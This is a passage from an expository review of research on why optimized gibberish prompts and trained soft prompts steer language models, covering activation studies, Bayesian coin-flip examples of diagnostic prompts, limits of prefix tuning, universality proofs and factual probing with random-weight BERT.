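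The difference between the overlap within a type of prompt and the overlap between types may be smaller than it looks. The procedure as printed also compares each prompt with itself, which always gives 100%. If the averages include those pairs, they exaggerate the overlap within a type. With ten prompts, removing the self-comparisons would lower an average of 33% to about 26%, the same as the highest figure between types.

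A second result makes it unlikely that models process all unnatural input through a single pathway. The team trained simple classifiers to identify the type of prompt from the model's activations, then tested them on tasks left out of the training. The classifiers did well above chance at every layer, but they generally separated searched tokens from trained vectors more easily than from human prompts. If both kinds of optimized prompt used the same special pathway, we would expect the opposite. Searched tokens may have more in common with ordinary language than with trained vectors, perhaps because, like ordinary language, they are real tokens.

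Kervadec and colleagues also asked what the most distinctive units normally respond to. They selected units that strongly influenced the output and that one type of prompt activated often but the other two activated rarely. They ran Wikipedia text through the model and listed the tokens that activated these units most. The units typical of human prompts responded mainly to ordinary words, such as "makes" and "does". Those typical of soft prompts responded mostly to symbols, code and fragments of words. In the smaller model, the units typical of searched tokens responded to many programming terms, such as "iterator" and "filename", but the larger model's list had far more ordinary words.

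Only four units on each model met the criteria for searched tokens, so this evidence is limited. The selection also guaranteed that the units would differ between prompt types, and it can't show how much of the remaining processing the types share. The team suspects that the difference between human prompts and searched strings shrinks as models grow, which fits the longer list of ordinary words and somewhat higher overlap in the larger model.

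### What makes an optimized prompt recognizable?

In their 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues looked at the tokens in their twins and the activations the twins produce. Most vocabularies contain word fragments, which makes it hard to say what a string is made of, so they trained a small model with a whole-word vocabulary on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They searched for twins of 5,000 prompts and kept the 2,043 twins that came close enough to the originals. They also studied the twins from 17 open models.

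They scored each token's influence as the KL divergence between the output with the full prompt and the output without that token. In two examples from the story model, the final punctuation mark mattered most by far:

| Prompt | Influence of the final mark | Next most influential word |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | 14.8 | "Tom" (7.7) |
| Its twin, ending "waved glanced dancers." | 16.2 | "Bee" (2.8) |
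| "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." | 17.8 | "Bob" (1.1) |
| Its twin, ending "show puzzle!" | 14.0 | "Timothy" (2.6) |

A punctuation mark that ends a sentence makes the model likely to start a new one, and without it the model has to continue the old one. Across all the prompts, the most influential token in the base models was most often punctuation, and otherwise most often a noun. The natural prompts that the twins replace depended on punctuation and nouns in a similar way.

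The twins use rare tokens more often than ordinary text does. Melamed and colleagues could check the training text for the story model and a Pythia model, and most tokens in the twins were rarer there than those in the original prompts. The tokens used in the twins were also closer to equal in frequency. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, the original prompts scored 0.71 and the twins 0.90 for the story model, and 0.80 and 0.93 for Pythia.

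One proposed explanation for the rare tokens is that models have learned little about them, so they may give the search a stronger signal. A simpler possibility is that most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will find many of them, just as it finds gibberish because most possible strings are gibberish. Melamed and colleagues compared the twins' token frequencies with those of natural prompts but not random strings, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

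The classifiers that identified twins from a few numbers in the last token's activations are usually called probes. The researchers chose the numbers whose averages differed most between the natural prompts and the twins. The probes were accurate at many layers, which shows that the activations contain information about which kind of prompt the model received, but not that the model uses this information or processes the two kinds through different mechanisms. A probe could probably also distinguish requests in capital letters from requests in lower case, and few people would conclude from this that the model has a separate mechanism for capitals.

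The last token may be part of the explanation, since many natural prompts end with a period while one twin ends with a dollar sign, a bracket and a comma. But the probes did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from randomly generated ones, which is surprising if they detected only unusual tokens.

### Removing the features that tell them apart

An intervention is a stronger test than a probe because it changes the network and measures the result. Melamed and colleagues took the numbers that best separated twins from natural prompts, set them to zero at one layer at a time, and measured the effect by the overlap in the ten most probable next tokens. If the model processed gibberish through a separate mechanism that included these numbers, removing them should harm the model's predictions on the twins much more than on the natural prompts.

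At most layers, the removal harmed both kinds of prompt about equally, and more than removing numbers at random did. In some models the first and last layers were exceptions, with larger effects. The researchers had expected a difference between the two kinds of prompt, since the twins had been more sensitive to changes in their tokens.

This counts against a separate mechanism, though not decisively. Choosing numbers by the size of the difference favors those that are generally large, and setting them to zero may disrupt almost any input. The test also changed only one layer at a time, so it could miss a mechanism spread across several. A closer test of Kervadec and colleagues' claim would switch off the units activated mainly by gibberish and check whether gibberish prompts fail while readable ones keep working. They measured how strongly those units influence the output but did not switch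 them off.

The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that gibberish can be recognized from the model's activations. Only Melamed and colleagues tested whether the distinctive activations are part of a mechanism that gibberish depends on and sentences do not, and they found little sign of one. Low overlap is also hard to interpret without comparisons to other unusual inputs, such as a request in French or one full of spelling mistakes, which might also activate different units from plain English even though they work through their meaning.

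Melamed and colleagues also tracked how the predictions form across layers. They applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, as if the network ended there, and measured the KL divergence between the predictions for each twin and its original. In instruction-tuned models, the divergence was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell sharply in the last few. In base models, it tended to be higher from the start but also fell near the end. The middle layers may therefore process a twin and its original differently even though the final predictions are similar. The method is less reliable for earlier layers, because the output step is trained only on the last layer's activations. The same pattern might also appear between two readable paraphrases.

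### Other kinds of nonsense, and larger models

Ordinary words in the wrong order also change a network's activity. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that describe an activation vector using a few features from a long learned list. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. When the researchers shuffled the words of normal text, a Pythia model with 160 million weights activated more features. The increase was largest at the ninth of its 12 layers, where it averaged 81 features. Unusual activity is therefore not limited to optimized prompts. However, the autoencoders learned their features from normal text, and it may take more of them to describe unfamiliar activations.

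Duan and colleagues found signs that a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, handles garbled text partly as language. They removed tokens one at a time from garbled arithmetic problems and measured how far the final layer's vector at the last position moved. Tokens that also appeared in the readable problem tended to have more effect than the noise around them. When the researchers translated activations from the middle layers into words, some phrases came out in a more normal order. For example, a string whose useful words were "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives" produced a sequence that ended with "receives a salary".

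The researchers also report that the activations for a garbled problem became more like those for the readable version once a question followed. This is weaker evidence of understanding, because both texts then ended with the same question. The garbled strings also kept many words from the original, and the method worked much worse when they excluded those words. A model that extracts keywords from such a string does what the message view predicts, but the result may not apply to strings with fewer readable words.

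The main limit on all this evidence is model size. Kervadec and colleagues tested models of up to 1.3 billion weights and Melamed and colleagues up to 3 billion, and even the Llama model dates from 2024. Suresh and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models. If the difference between how models process gibberish and sentences does shrink with size, results from small models will overstate it for larger ones.

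In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared how 16 models, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, represent the same inputs. For each model, they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. They then checked how closely two models agreed on the ranking of those distances, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for natural sentences. The correlation was about 0.48 for sentences with one made-up word, 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for grammatical sentences full of made-up words, and 0.31 for lists of made-up words.

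Models therefore agree to some extent about which meaningless inputs are alike, so their responses to nonsense are not entirely specific to each network. This might help explain why some gibberish prompts transfer between models, although Wu and Khosla did not test optimized prompts. The advantage of natural sentences was larger in later layers than in the first, which suggests that the networks use meaning and grammar more as they process a text. Agreement on made-up words need not involve meaning, since two models could both place "blick" near "blicket" because the spellings are similar.

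## Why can the best prompt for a pure predictor look strange?

Even an ideal predictor, which only weighs evidence about what text comes next and does so perfectly, can respond best to a prompt that looks wrong for the task. So a gibberish prompt's success doesn't prove that the model is doing something other than using this evidence. Coin flips are the clearest example because a reader can check every step.

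### Two coins and five flips

Suppose a predictor is trained on long sequences of coin flips. Half come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 70% of the time. The sequences aren't labeled by coin, so the coin is a hidden source of the kind Xie and colleagues describe. We want the predictor to continue as the 70% coin would, and we can influence it only by choosing the flips in its prompt.

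Before the prompt, the two coins are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each flip multiplies the odds in favor of the 70% coin by the ratio of that flip's probabilities under the two coins. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 for heads and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for tails. After h heads and t tails, in any order:

odds = 3.5ʰ × 0.375ᵗ

The weight on the 70% coin is w = odds / (1 + odds), and the forecast is the weighted average of what the two coins would do:

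P(heads next | prompt) = w × 0.7 + (1 − w) × 0.2

These are the results for prompts of five flips:

| Prompt | Odds for the 70% coin | Weight on it | Forecast of heads | How often the 70% coin gives this count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 525 to 1 | 0.998 | 69.9% | 17% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 56 to 1 | 0.983 | 69.1% | 36% |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 6 to 1 | 0.858 | 62.9% | 31% |
| 2 heads, 3 tails | 0.65 to 1 | 0.392 | 39.6% | 13% |

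The best prompt is five heads. The training text contains only two coins, neither of which always lands heads, so the flips can only be evidence for one coin over the other. A person would more likely write three or four heads out of five, since that is what a 70% coin usually gives, and might expect five heads to make the predictor forecast heads every time.

### Diagnostic and typical prompts

A typical prompt resembles what the desired source usually produces, while a diagnostic prompt is much more probable under that source than under the alternatives. Only how diagnostic the prompt is affects the weight the predictor gives each source. For example, two tails in five flips are quite normal for the 70% coin, but each tail lowers that coin's weight because the other coin lands tails more often.

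The best prompt in this example is only mildly odd. Five heads is an unusual count for the 70% coin, but it is still that coin's most likely exact sequence (17%, compared with 7% for any particular sequence with one tail). A different training text can make the best prompt much stranger. If the other coin landed heads 95% of the time instead of 20%, each tail would multiply the odds for the 70% coin by 6, and each head by about 0.74. The best five-flip prompt for the 70% coin would then be five tails, even though that coin mostly lands heads. It gives five tails only about once in 400 attempts, but the 95% coin almost never does, so the odds would be 7,776 to 1 in favor of the 70% coin.

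The desired coin is the same in both cases, but the best prompt is reversed. Someone who knew the task but not the training text could not explain either prompt.

Words can be diagnostic in the same way. "Tbsp" is a much better sign of a recipe than "the", although recipes contain "the" more often. A string made only of words like "tbsp" would not look like any recipe. The string that Shin and colleagues found for film reviews, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", looks a little like this. Unlike coin flips, though, words in a text depend on one another, so the comparison is loose.

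### Trying every possible prompt

An ordinary search might produce a strange prompt just because it searched poorly. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by trying every possible prompt up to limits of 5, 10 and 15 flips. With a limit of 15, there are 65,534 possible prompts. They tested the ideal predictor, which they could calculate exactly, and more than 1,000 small networks trained on sequences of two symbols, including transformers and older recurrent designs. They scored each prompt by the average loss on sequences from the target coin. For the ideal predictor trained on the 20% and 70% coins, the best prompt for the 70% coin was always all heads.

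They also describe the best prompts formally. A prompting strategy assigns a prompt to each task. Wenliang and colleagues prove that, for tasks in the training mixture, choosing the prompt with the lowest loss for each task maximizes this difference:

information the prompt gives about the continuation − average mismatch with the predictor

The first part is high when the prompts for different tasks are easy to tell apart. The mismatch is the KL divergence between the continuations a prompt is meant to produce under the strategy and those the predictor forecasts after it. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that people who prompt by intuition consider only the first part.

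Neither part rewards a resemblance between the prompt and the task, so the best prompt is in general neither a typical sample of the task nor its most likely sequence. As they acknowledge, though, the formula only rearranges the definition of a good prompt. It does not show how often the best prompt will look odd, which depends on the training text. With a limit of ten flips, the ideal predictor's best prompts include:

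| Coins in the training text | Target | Flips to predict | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 70% heads | 70% heads | 10 | 10 heads |
| 20% and 70% heads | 60% heads | 1 | 5 heads, 5 tails |
| Every bias equally likely | 70% heads | 10 | 7 heads, 3 tails |
| Biases towards tails more likely | 70% heads | 10 | 8 heads, 2 tails |

In the third case the best prompt looks just like the task, so strange prompts aren't inevitable, even for an ideal predictor. In these cases they arise when the training text contains only a few kinds of source or favors some over others, as real text surely does.

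### A target missing from the training text

The second row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because no coin in the training text lands heads 60% of the time. The predictor can still forecast 60% for the next flip by mixing its two coins, with a weight of 0.8 on the 70% coin, or odds of 4 to 1. Two heads and one tail give odds of 4.6 to 1, and no other prompt of up to nine flips comes closer. Five heads and five tails give 3.9 to 1, which is slightly closer.

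The best prompt for a 60% coin is therefore half tails. The mismatch grows with longer prompts, because the evidence from heads and tails has to stay nearly balanced to keep the odds at 4 to 1. By the formula for the odds, the share of heads approaches 44%.

The best prompt length also changes abruptly. It stays at three flips for every length limit from three to nine, then jumps to ten. A researcher who tried prompts of up to nine flips would conclude that short prompts work best. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that similar findings about language models may arise partly because researchers search too few of the longer prompts, whose number grows rapidly with length.

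When the predictor has to forecast a long sequence, each new flip also counts as evidence, and flips from a 60% coin gradually shift the weight to the 70% coin whatever the prompt was. The prompt mainly affects the first few forecasts, so the best prompt depends on the length of the sequence, in a way that is hard to predict without doing the calculation.

### Searching with limited data

Real searches score prompts on a limited sample of the desired text, so Wenliang and colleagues drew samples of 10 to 10,000 sequences from the target coin and repeated the exhaustive search on each. In the simplest version, every sequence is a single flip of the 70% coin. Ten such flips include exactly six heads about 20% of the time. When they do, a prompt of two heads and one tail scores higher than one of five heads, because its forecast of 61% heads is closer to the sample's 60% than a forecast of 69.9%.

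More data does not always help. With a limit of five flips, their formula gives these chances of finding the true best prompt:

| Flips in the sample | Chance of choosing five heads |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 68% |

The search chooses five heads only if the sample has at least 7 heads in 10 flips, or at least 70 in 100, and getting at least 70 in 100 is less likely than getting at least 7 in 10. Even with large samples, the choice depends a lot on chance because the runner-up, four heads, is so close, with a forecast of 69.7%.

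When the sample is large, a prompt that scores highest by luck is hardly worse than the best one, so luck has little effect on performance. But it does make the prompt harder to interpret, because two searches on the same predictor can return different prompts, and the details of each may reflect the sample more than the predictor. Searches on language models often use only about 200 examples to choose among vastly more strings, so some of the odd tokens they find may be there only by luck.

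Trained networks add further oddities. With the 60% coin as the target and a limit of 15 flips, many searches on networks ended near ten heads and five tails, while searches on the ideal predictor did not cluster there. Wenliang and colleagues note that the training text does not explain the difference. The networks' forecasts were nearly ideal on ordinary training sequences, so small imperfections can change which prompt works best.

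### Why an expert's example may not be the best prompt

People often prompt a model with examples of expert work. Wenliang and colleagues tested this practice with a two-armed bandit, a game with two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. A player has to try both to find the better one without wasting too many turns on the worse.

In each training sequence, a simulated player made eight plays on one pair of machines, then 300 plays on a new pair. The player's skill varied between sequences, from random choices to Thompson sampling, a strategy that becomes optimal in the long run. The first eight plays gave evidence of the player's skill but no information about the new machines. A predictor trained on these sequences could then play the game itself by choosing moves with the probabilities it forecast. The researchers looked for the eight-play prompt that led to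 the highest winnings, out of 65,536 possible combinations of moves and payouts.

In the best prompts, the player tries one machine, wins nothing, then switches to the other and stays there, winning every time. (The last payout makes no difference, because no move follows it.) These prompts led to higher winnings than average demonstrations by the expert player, which had to be about four times as long to do equally well. A prompt that a researcher wrote by intuition also did worse, and one in which the player kept trying both machines did worst.

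The winning prompts seem odd because they show so little exploration, even though exploring is an important part of playing well. But a long run of wins makes it obvious which machine is better, and a player who then never switches is probably skilled. When both machines pay about equally, an expert's choices look much more like random ones. The best prompt shows an easy game played correctly because that is better evidence of skill than a typical game.

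Expert demonstrations can still make good prompts. With the right luck, an expert could easily have played the winning sequence, so a carefully chosen demonstration could be optimal. The comparison was between the best of 65,536 prompts and the average demonstration, and some demonstrations must have done better than that average.

### A test with film reviews

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor for real text, so Wenliang and colleagues could only look for similar patterns in language models. They further trained GPT-2 and a small base version of Gemma 3 on film reviews. They had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write positive and negative comments of up to about 20 words, and measured which comments made real positive or negative reviews most probable when used as prompts.

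The best prompts averaged about three words. For Gemma, they matched the tone of the target reviews, such as "An easy 10 out of 10." for positive reviews and "Hooey." for negative ones. GPT-2's best prompts matched the tone less consistently, and "Already forgetting about it." was among them for both kinds of review. Perhaps that comment mainly indicates an informal review by an ordinary viewer, which would make either kind more probable, but the experiment did not test this.

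Finding one of the best prompts was again unreliable. It took about 1,700 reviews to have a 50% chance of finding one, and the chance was very low with 250.

The experiment gives only weak support for the idea that strange prompts work best on language models. Every candidate was a readable comment on a film, so the search could not have found gibberish, and most of the winners make sense. Short comments may have done well because they fit many films, without the specific details, such as praise for the animation, that a longer comment might include.

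### What a strange prompt is evidence for

The evidence view therefore predicts that some of the best prompts will look odd to anyone who does not know the training text, which is nearly everyone. The control view also predicts odd prompts. A result that is about equally probable under two explanations hardly changes the odds between them, so the strangeness of gibberish prompts is not, on its own, a reason to prefer the control view.

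The strangeness of the best prompt is not a reason to prefer the evidence view either, because a person with enough imagination could explain almost any string as a sign of some hidden source. Such an explanation is much easier to test when the training text is available. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues used Pythia's training text to check how often the last token of a gibberish string came before the first token of the continuation.

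A stronger test is to use the hidden sources to design a prompt. Baker, Pathak and colleagues did this in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) for small transformers trained on sequences of two symbols. They had the network generate 5,000 long sequences with no prompt and used these to estimate which sources it had learned. Without running the network again, they then looked for a prompt that would put the most weight on sources with the desired output.

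On a network trained on sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before, Baker and colleagues' method usually found one of the three best of the 64 possible six-symbol prompts for matching a target distribution. Greedy coordinate gradient did clearly worse. But when the goal was to produce balanced brackets after a 50-symbol prompt, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded 61% of the time and their method about 2%. Hidden sources can thus be enough to find good prompts for a toy predictor, though not always. Baker and colleagues add that real transformers fit this account "at best loosely".

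Instruction tuning makes real models even less like the predictors in the coin examples. Wenliang and colleagues point out that a user can ask a chat model in plain words for a sequence with 70% ones, which their theory doesn't cover. They suggest that tuning might make the model's prior weights on different sources more even, which would reduce the need for odd prompts.

### Strings that almost never occur

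A bigger problem in applying the coin results to gibberish is that every sequence of flips can occur in the training text, while most gibberish never does. The 20% coin lands heads five times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, but a predictor with enough training will have been trained on such runs and learned what tends to follow them. Kervadec and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 30,000 for searched prompts on one model, and a ten-token string with that perplexity has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

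If a prompt is impossible under every source, Bayes' rule gives each source a weight of 0/0, which is undefined. Xie and colleagues assume that every change of hidden state has at least some minimum probability under the right source, mainly to rule out prompts that are impossible under that source.

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) study instructions that never occurred with the intended task in training. In one example, a speaker of Indian English uses "revert" to mean "reply", but the model was trained on text where the word mainly means "undo", as in programming. They prove that solved examples can outweigh a single misleading instruction, because each example adds evidence while the instruction's effect stays the same size. The training text does not determine how to assign probabilities to the instruction, so they have to choose a way for the proof.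 A real model will behave as predicted only if its probabilities stay close to the ones they chose. Most gibberish prompts found by search also come without solved examples, so nothing else in the prompt would correct a wrong interpretation.

Bayes' rule still gives an answer for a string that is merely very improbable, but a network may not have learned it. Training lowers the loss only on text in the training set, and a poor response to a string that never occurs there doesn't raise that loss. Two networks could make the same predictions on all of their training text and still respond differently to the same gibberish. Wakayama and Suzuki's upper bound on how far a simplified transformer can depart from the ideal predictor grows as the inputs in the prompt become less like those in training. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will do well on gibberish, though it might,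 since gibberish consists of familiar tokens and the network could generalize from those.

Real models also depart from ideal prediction on less extreme inputs. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that after three inputs that broke an established pattern, the response of 14 language models measured between 0.09 and 0.43 on a scale where a Bayesian predictor would exceed 0.80, even one that initially gave the correct explanation only a 0.5% chance. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that pretrained models break the exact rules of Bayesian prediction, for example by depending on the order of examples when order should not matter, but that their forecasts can still be close to Bayesian overall.

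There is some evidence that networks handle familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources such as biased dice. For familiar sources, the activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per source, and the weights followed Bayes' rule closely. When the researchers changed these weights in the activations, the forecasts changed to match, so the forecasts depended on an internal state that represented how strongly the evidence supported each source.

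When the training text came from many sources, the transformers could also predict sequences from new ones. They did this using a second set of directions in the activations, nearly at right angles to the first. Removing the first set ruined predictions for the main familiar sources but had little effect on predictions for new ones, and removing the second set did the reverse.

Yan and colleagues found a similar separation in nearly all of 12 pretrained language models when they compared ordinary word tasks, such as giving antonyms, with unnatural variants. They observed these models' activations but did not change them. They did not test optimized prompts, so we don't know whether gibberish makes a model weigh familiar sources, uses the second set of directions or does neither.

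## Do soft prompts inform a predictor or take over its workings?

A soft prompt could work like very informative text, which the network uses as it would any other evidence. It could also push the network into a state that no evidence would produce. Coin flips can again help to distinguish these possibilities. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a different coin, equally likely to have any bias from 0% to 100% heads. The researchers then froze the networks and looked for prompts that would make them predict a particular kind of coin.

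### Six vectors against six flips

The first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible prompts of six flips, and also trained soft prompts of six vectors on 50-flip sequences from the target coin. They used a one-layer Transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and carries a running state forward. In both networks, the soft prompt led to optimal forecasts, but even the best six-flip prompt did not.

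Laplace's rule explains why the flips fall short. It gives the ideal forecast when every bias is equally likely in advance:

P(heads next) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After six flips, the forecast is 1/8 (12.5%) with no heads, 2/8 (25%) with one and higher with more, so no prompt of six flips gives 20%.

A shorter prompt can bring the forecast to 20% but can't keep it there. After three tails the forecast is 1/5, or 20%, but if the next flip is heads, it jumps to 2/6, or 33%. Someone who knew the coin's bias would keep forecasting 20% whatever happened. A prompt needs many flips to come close to this. After 98 flips with 19 heads, the forecast is 20/100, and another heads moves it only to 21/101, or 20.8%. Genewein and colleagues argue that a long enough hard prompt always exists when the target is a single source that the training text includes. The six vectors therefore had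 the same effect as a much longer run of flips.

This would fit the evidence view if the vectors acted as concentrated evidence. The trained networks' activations give some support for that, because one main direction tracks the number of flips so far and another tracks the balance of heads and tails, so a soft prompt could in principle imitate a long run with 20% heads. But after the soft prompt, the Transformer's activations lay outside the range that real flips produce.

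The researchers also trained prompts whose vectors were blends of heads and tails, such as one-fifth heads and four-fifths tails, but these prompts did not produce optimal forecasts. So, at least here, the whole effect can't be explained by the network treating a trained vector as a blend of real tokens. However, the unusual state did not disrupt the network's later processing. Its forecasts stayed good for 200 flips, four times the length used to train the prompt.

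### A target that no prompt reached

For the second target, half of the sequences came from a 20% coin and half from an 80% coin. An ideal predictor for this mixture soon settles on one of the two. Each heads multiplies the odds for the 80% coin by 4 (0.8 / 0.2), and each tails divides them by 4. Without a prompt, an ideal predictor trained on every bias follows Laplace's rule instead:

| Flips so far | Ideal forecast of heads for the two coins | Laplace's rule |
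|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 heads | 68% | 67% |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 76% | 58% |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 80% | 75% |

No prompt made of coin flips can turn the second predictor into the first. The second predictor starts with equal weight on every bias, and Genewein and colleagues prove that after any sequence of flips, its weights form a single peak. More flips only make that peak narrower, while the two-coin target has two peaks, at 20% and 80%, with nothing between them.

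The proof does not cover soft prompts, but none of those tested got around this limit. They improved the forecasts somewhat but fell short of the ideal with both six and 25 vectors. Changing the weights worked, both with full fine-tuning and, in the Transformer, with LoRA.

The trained vectors failed to reach the same target that evidence can't reach, which would be odd if they could simply take over the network. This suggests that a soft prompt on a trained network works largely through the network's learned way of updating its forecasts. But this is only one target, and training may have missed a soft prompt that would reach it.

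### Prompting a network that has learned nothing

Genewein and colleagues then ran the same search on untrained networks with random weights. With a soft prompt of six vectors, the untrained Transformer made nearly optimal forecasts for both the two-coin mixture and coins of every bias. No other kind of prompt had much effect. The untrained LSTM hardly responded even to soft prompts, although training those prompts was slow and may not have finished.

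An untrained network has not learned which sources exist or how likely each one is, so a prompt has nothing to update. Neither the evidence view nor the message view can explain the Transformer's forecasts. All the information about coins came from the 256,000 sequences the researchers used to train the prompt, so the effect is a clear case of control.

The prompt also did more than fix a single answer, since predicting coins of every bias requires forecasts that change with the flips, as those from Laplace's rule do. One possible explanation is that attention averages over earlier positions even when its weights are random, so the activations already reflect the share of heads. The prompt may only have to shift these activations into a range that the output layer turns into sensible forecasts. An LSTM, by contrast, has no direct access to earlier positions, and the prompt's influence may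 fade from its running state.

The control was also fragile. The untrained Transformer's forecasts became much worse soon after the 50 flips used to train the prompt, whereas the trained network's forecasts stayed good for 200 flips when the target was a single coin. The comparison is loose because the targets differed, but it suggests that training gives a network a stable way of predicting that a soft prompt alone does not.

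### Drawing out a skill or putting one in

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue from the mathematics of attention that prompts mostly draw out what a network has already learned rather than add something new. Their argument covers prefixes, so it also applies to soft and hard prompts, which can do less than prefixes can.

As before, α is the share of a layer's attention that goes to the prefix. Each position's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the prefix leaves the scores of the input's tokens unchanged, so they all lose the same proportion:

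new attention = old attention × (1 − α)

Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to one word, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%, and the first still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix also adds its own value vector to the layer's output. With one prefix vector, this addition always has the same direction, and the input affects only its strength. A longer prefix could vary the direction, but Petrov and colleagues found that the model divided attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input.

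They tested what this means for learning by training small transformers on sequences of digits and then adding prefixes:

| Skills from the original training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort upwards | Sort downwards | 0% |
| Sort upwards, sort downwards, add 1, add 2 | Each of the four | 90% to 98% |
| The same four | Sort upwards, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |

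Petrov and colleagues' model, trained on four tasks, did each one about a quarter of the time before they added a prefix, because nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted. They suggest that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel, and that the constant shift the prefix adds to the network's internal state makes the next layer select one. This fits the control view in that the prefix works by shifting the internal state, but it also fits the evidence view, because the prefix selects a kind of continuation that the model already produced.

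LoRA reached 92% on the counting task with as many trained parameters as a prefix that scored 0%, so the failures were not due to a lack of parameters. Full fine-tuning reached 85% on sorting digits in descending order. It can change the attention between positions, so the model can learn to look for the largest digit first.

The limit on attention is strict only within one layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so it can alter the second layer's relative attention too. In their work on PrefixMemory-Tuning, Wang and colleagues report that prefixes significantly change attention patterns in real language models, especially when the prefix is long. Because prefixes still performed badly there, Wang and colleagues doubt that fixed attention is the reason. Their finding is compatible with the formula, since some of the change may be attention lost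 to the prefix and some may arise in later layers. But the toy experiments are then a weak guide to what a prefix can't do in a deep model.

### Proofs that a prompt can do anything

Other proofs, including one by Petrov and colleagues themselves, seem to give prompts unlimited power. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways (3 × 3 × 3) to assign a one-token answer to each one-token input. A one-token prompt can select at most three of them, but Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single trained vector can select any of the 27. This works because the vector's numbers list the answer for each input, and the network looks it up.

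The same researchers later showed that some transformers can approximate any function from sequences to sequences when given the right prefix. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also gives a universality result, but it describes a dataset that a fixed single-layer transformer can't learn through prompt tuning. Two examples in the dataset share a token, and the prompt can't adjust the outputs for that token separately for each example.

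The two kinds of result are compatible because the universality proofs use a network chosen to suit the prompts, while someone using a language model has to work with weights trained to predict text. Petrov and colleagues point out that real transformers do not work by looking up answers stored in a vector.

Hard prompts have less capacity even in theory. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for some sets of questions, hard prompts cannot make any fixed transformer give every possible set of answers if the prompts' length can grow only as a fixed power of the answers' length. This is probably because, with enough questions, there are more possible sets of answers than prompts.

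The difference also appears in a real model. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, it produced 24,426 different continuations. Using single trained vectors as prompts instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) makes the strongest claim about untrained networks. It uses a system of 1,857 rules for rewriting strings. At each step, the system finds the rule for the string's first two symbols, adds the one or two symbols given by that rule to the end, and deletes the first symbol. With unlimited memory and enough steps, the system can carry out any computation. A language model that applies every rule correctly can therefore also carry out any computation, if its text can grow without limit.

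For Llama 4, an automated search found a system prompt that made the model apply all 1,857 rules correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained models, leaving their random weights unchanged. They trained one extra network to translate each of the system's 249 symbols into an input for the model, and another to translate the model's outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, several kinds of untrained network applied every rule correctly. The researchers conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but does not give it its computing power.

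The proof is correct, but it shows little about how ordinary prompts work. The code replaces every symbol that enters or leaves the model, whereas an ordinary prompt is placed before an input. In this extreme case, the translating networks also learned from the rules, so they put in much of what the random network lacks. The random network only has to combine two codes in a way that lets the second translator tell the results apart.

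### Correct answers from a model that knows nothing

Researchers often use trained prompts to find out what a model knows, which assumes that the prompt draws out knowledge without adding any. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) tested this assumption on the 41 kinds of fact that Shin and colleagues had used with BERT. With the paper's soft prompts, the model got 48.6% of the facts right, about 6 points more than with AutoPrompt's strings.

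Some of these answers were predictable from the examples used to train the prompts, even though those examples included none of the test facts. In the examples about continents, 72% of the answers were "Antarctica". Some names also contained the answer, as with the BMW E9, which is made by BMW. A simple classifier that used only the training examples, and no language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right.

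Zhong and colleagues then trained soft prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which contained no facts. On a slightly smaller set of test facts, these prompts scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% on the trained BERT. Nearly all the correct answers came from giving the most common answer every time. The exception was the languages a person speaks, where the prompt sometimes produced correct answers for both English and French speakers. The optimizer had put this information into the prompt vectors.

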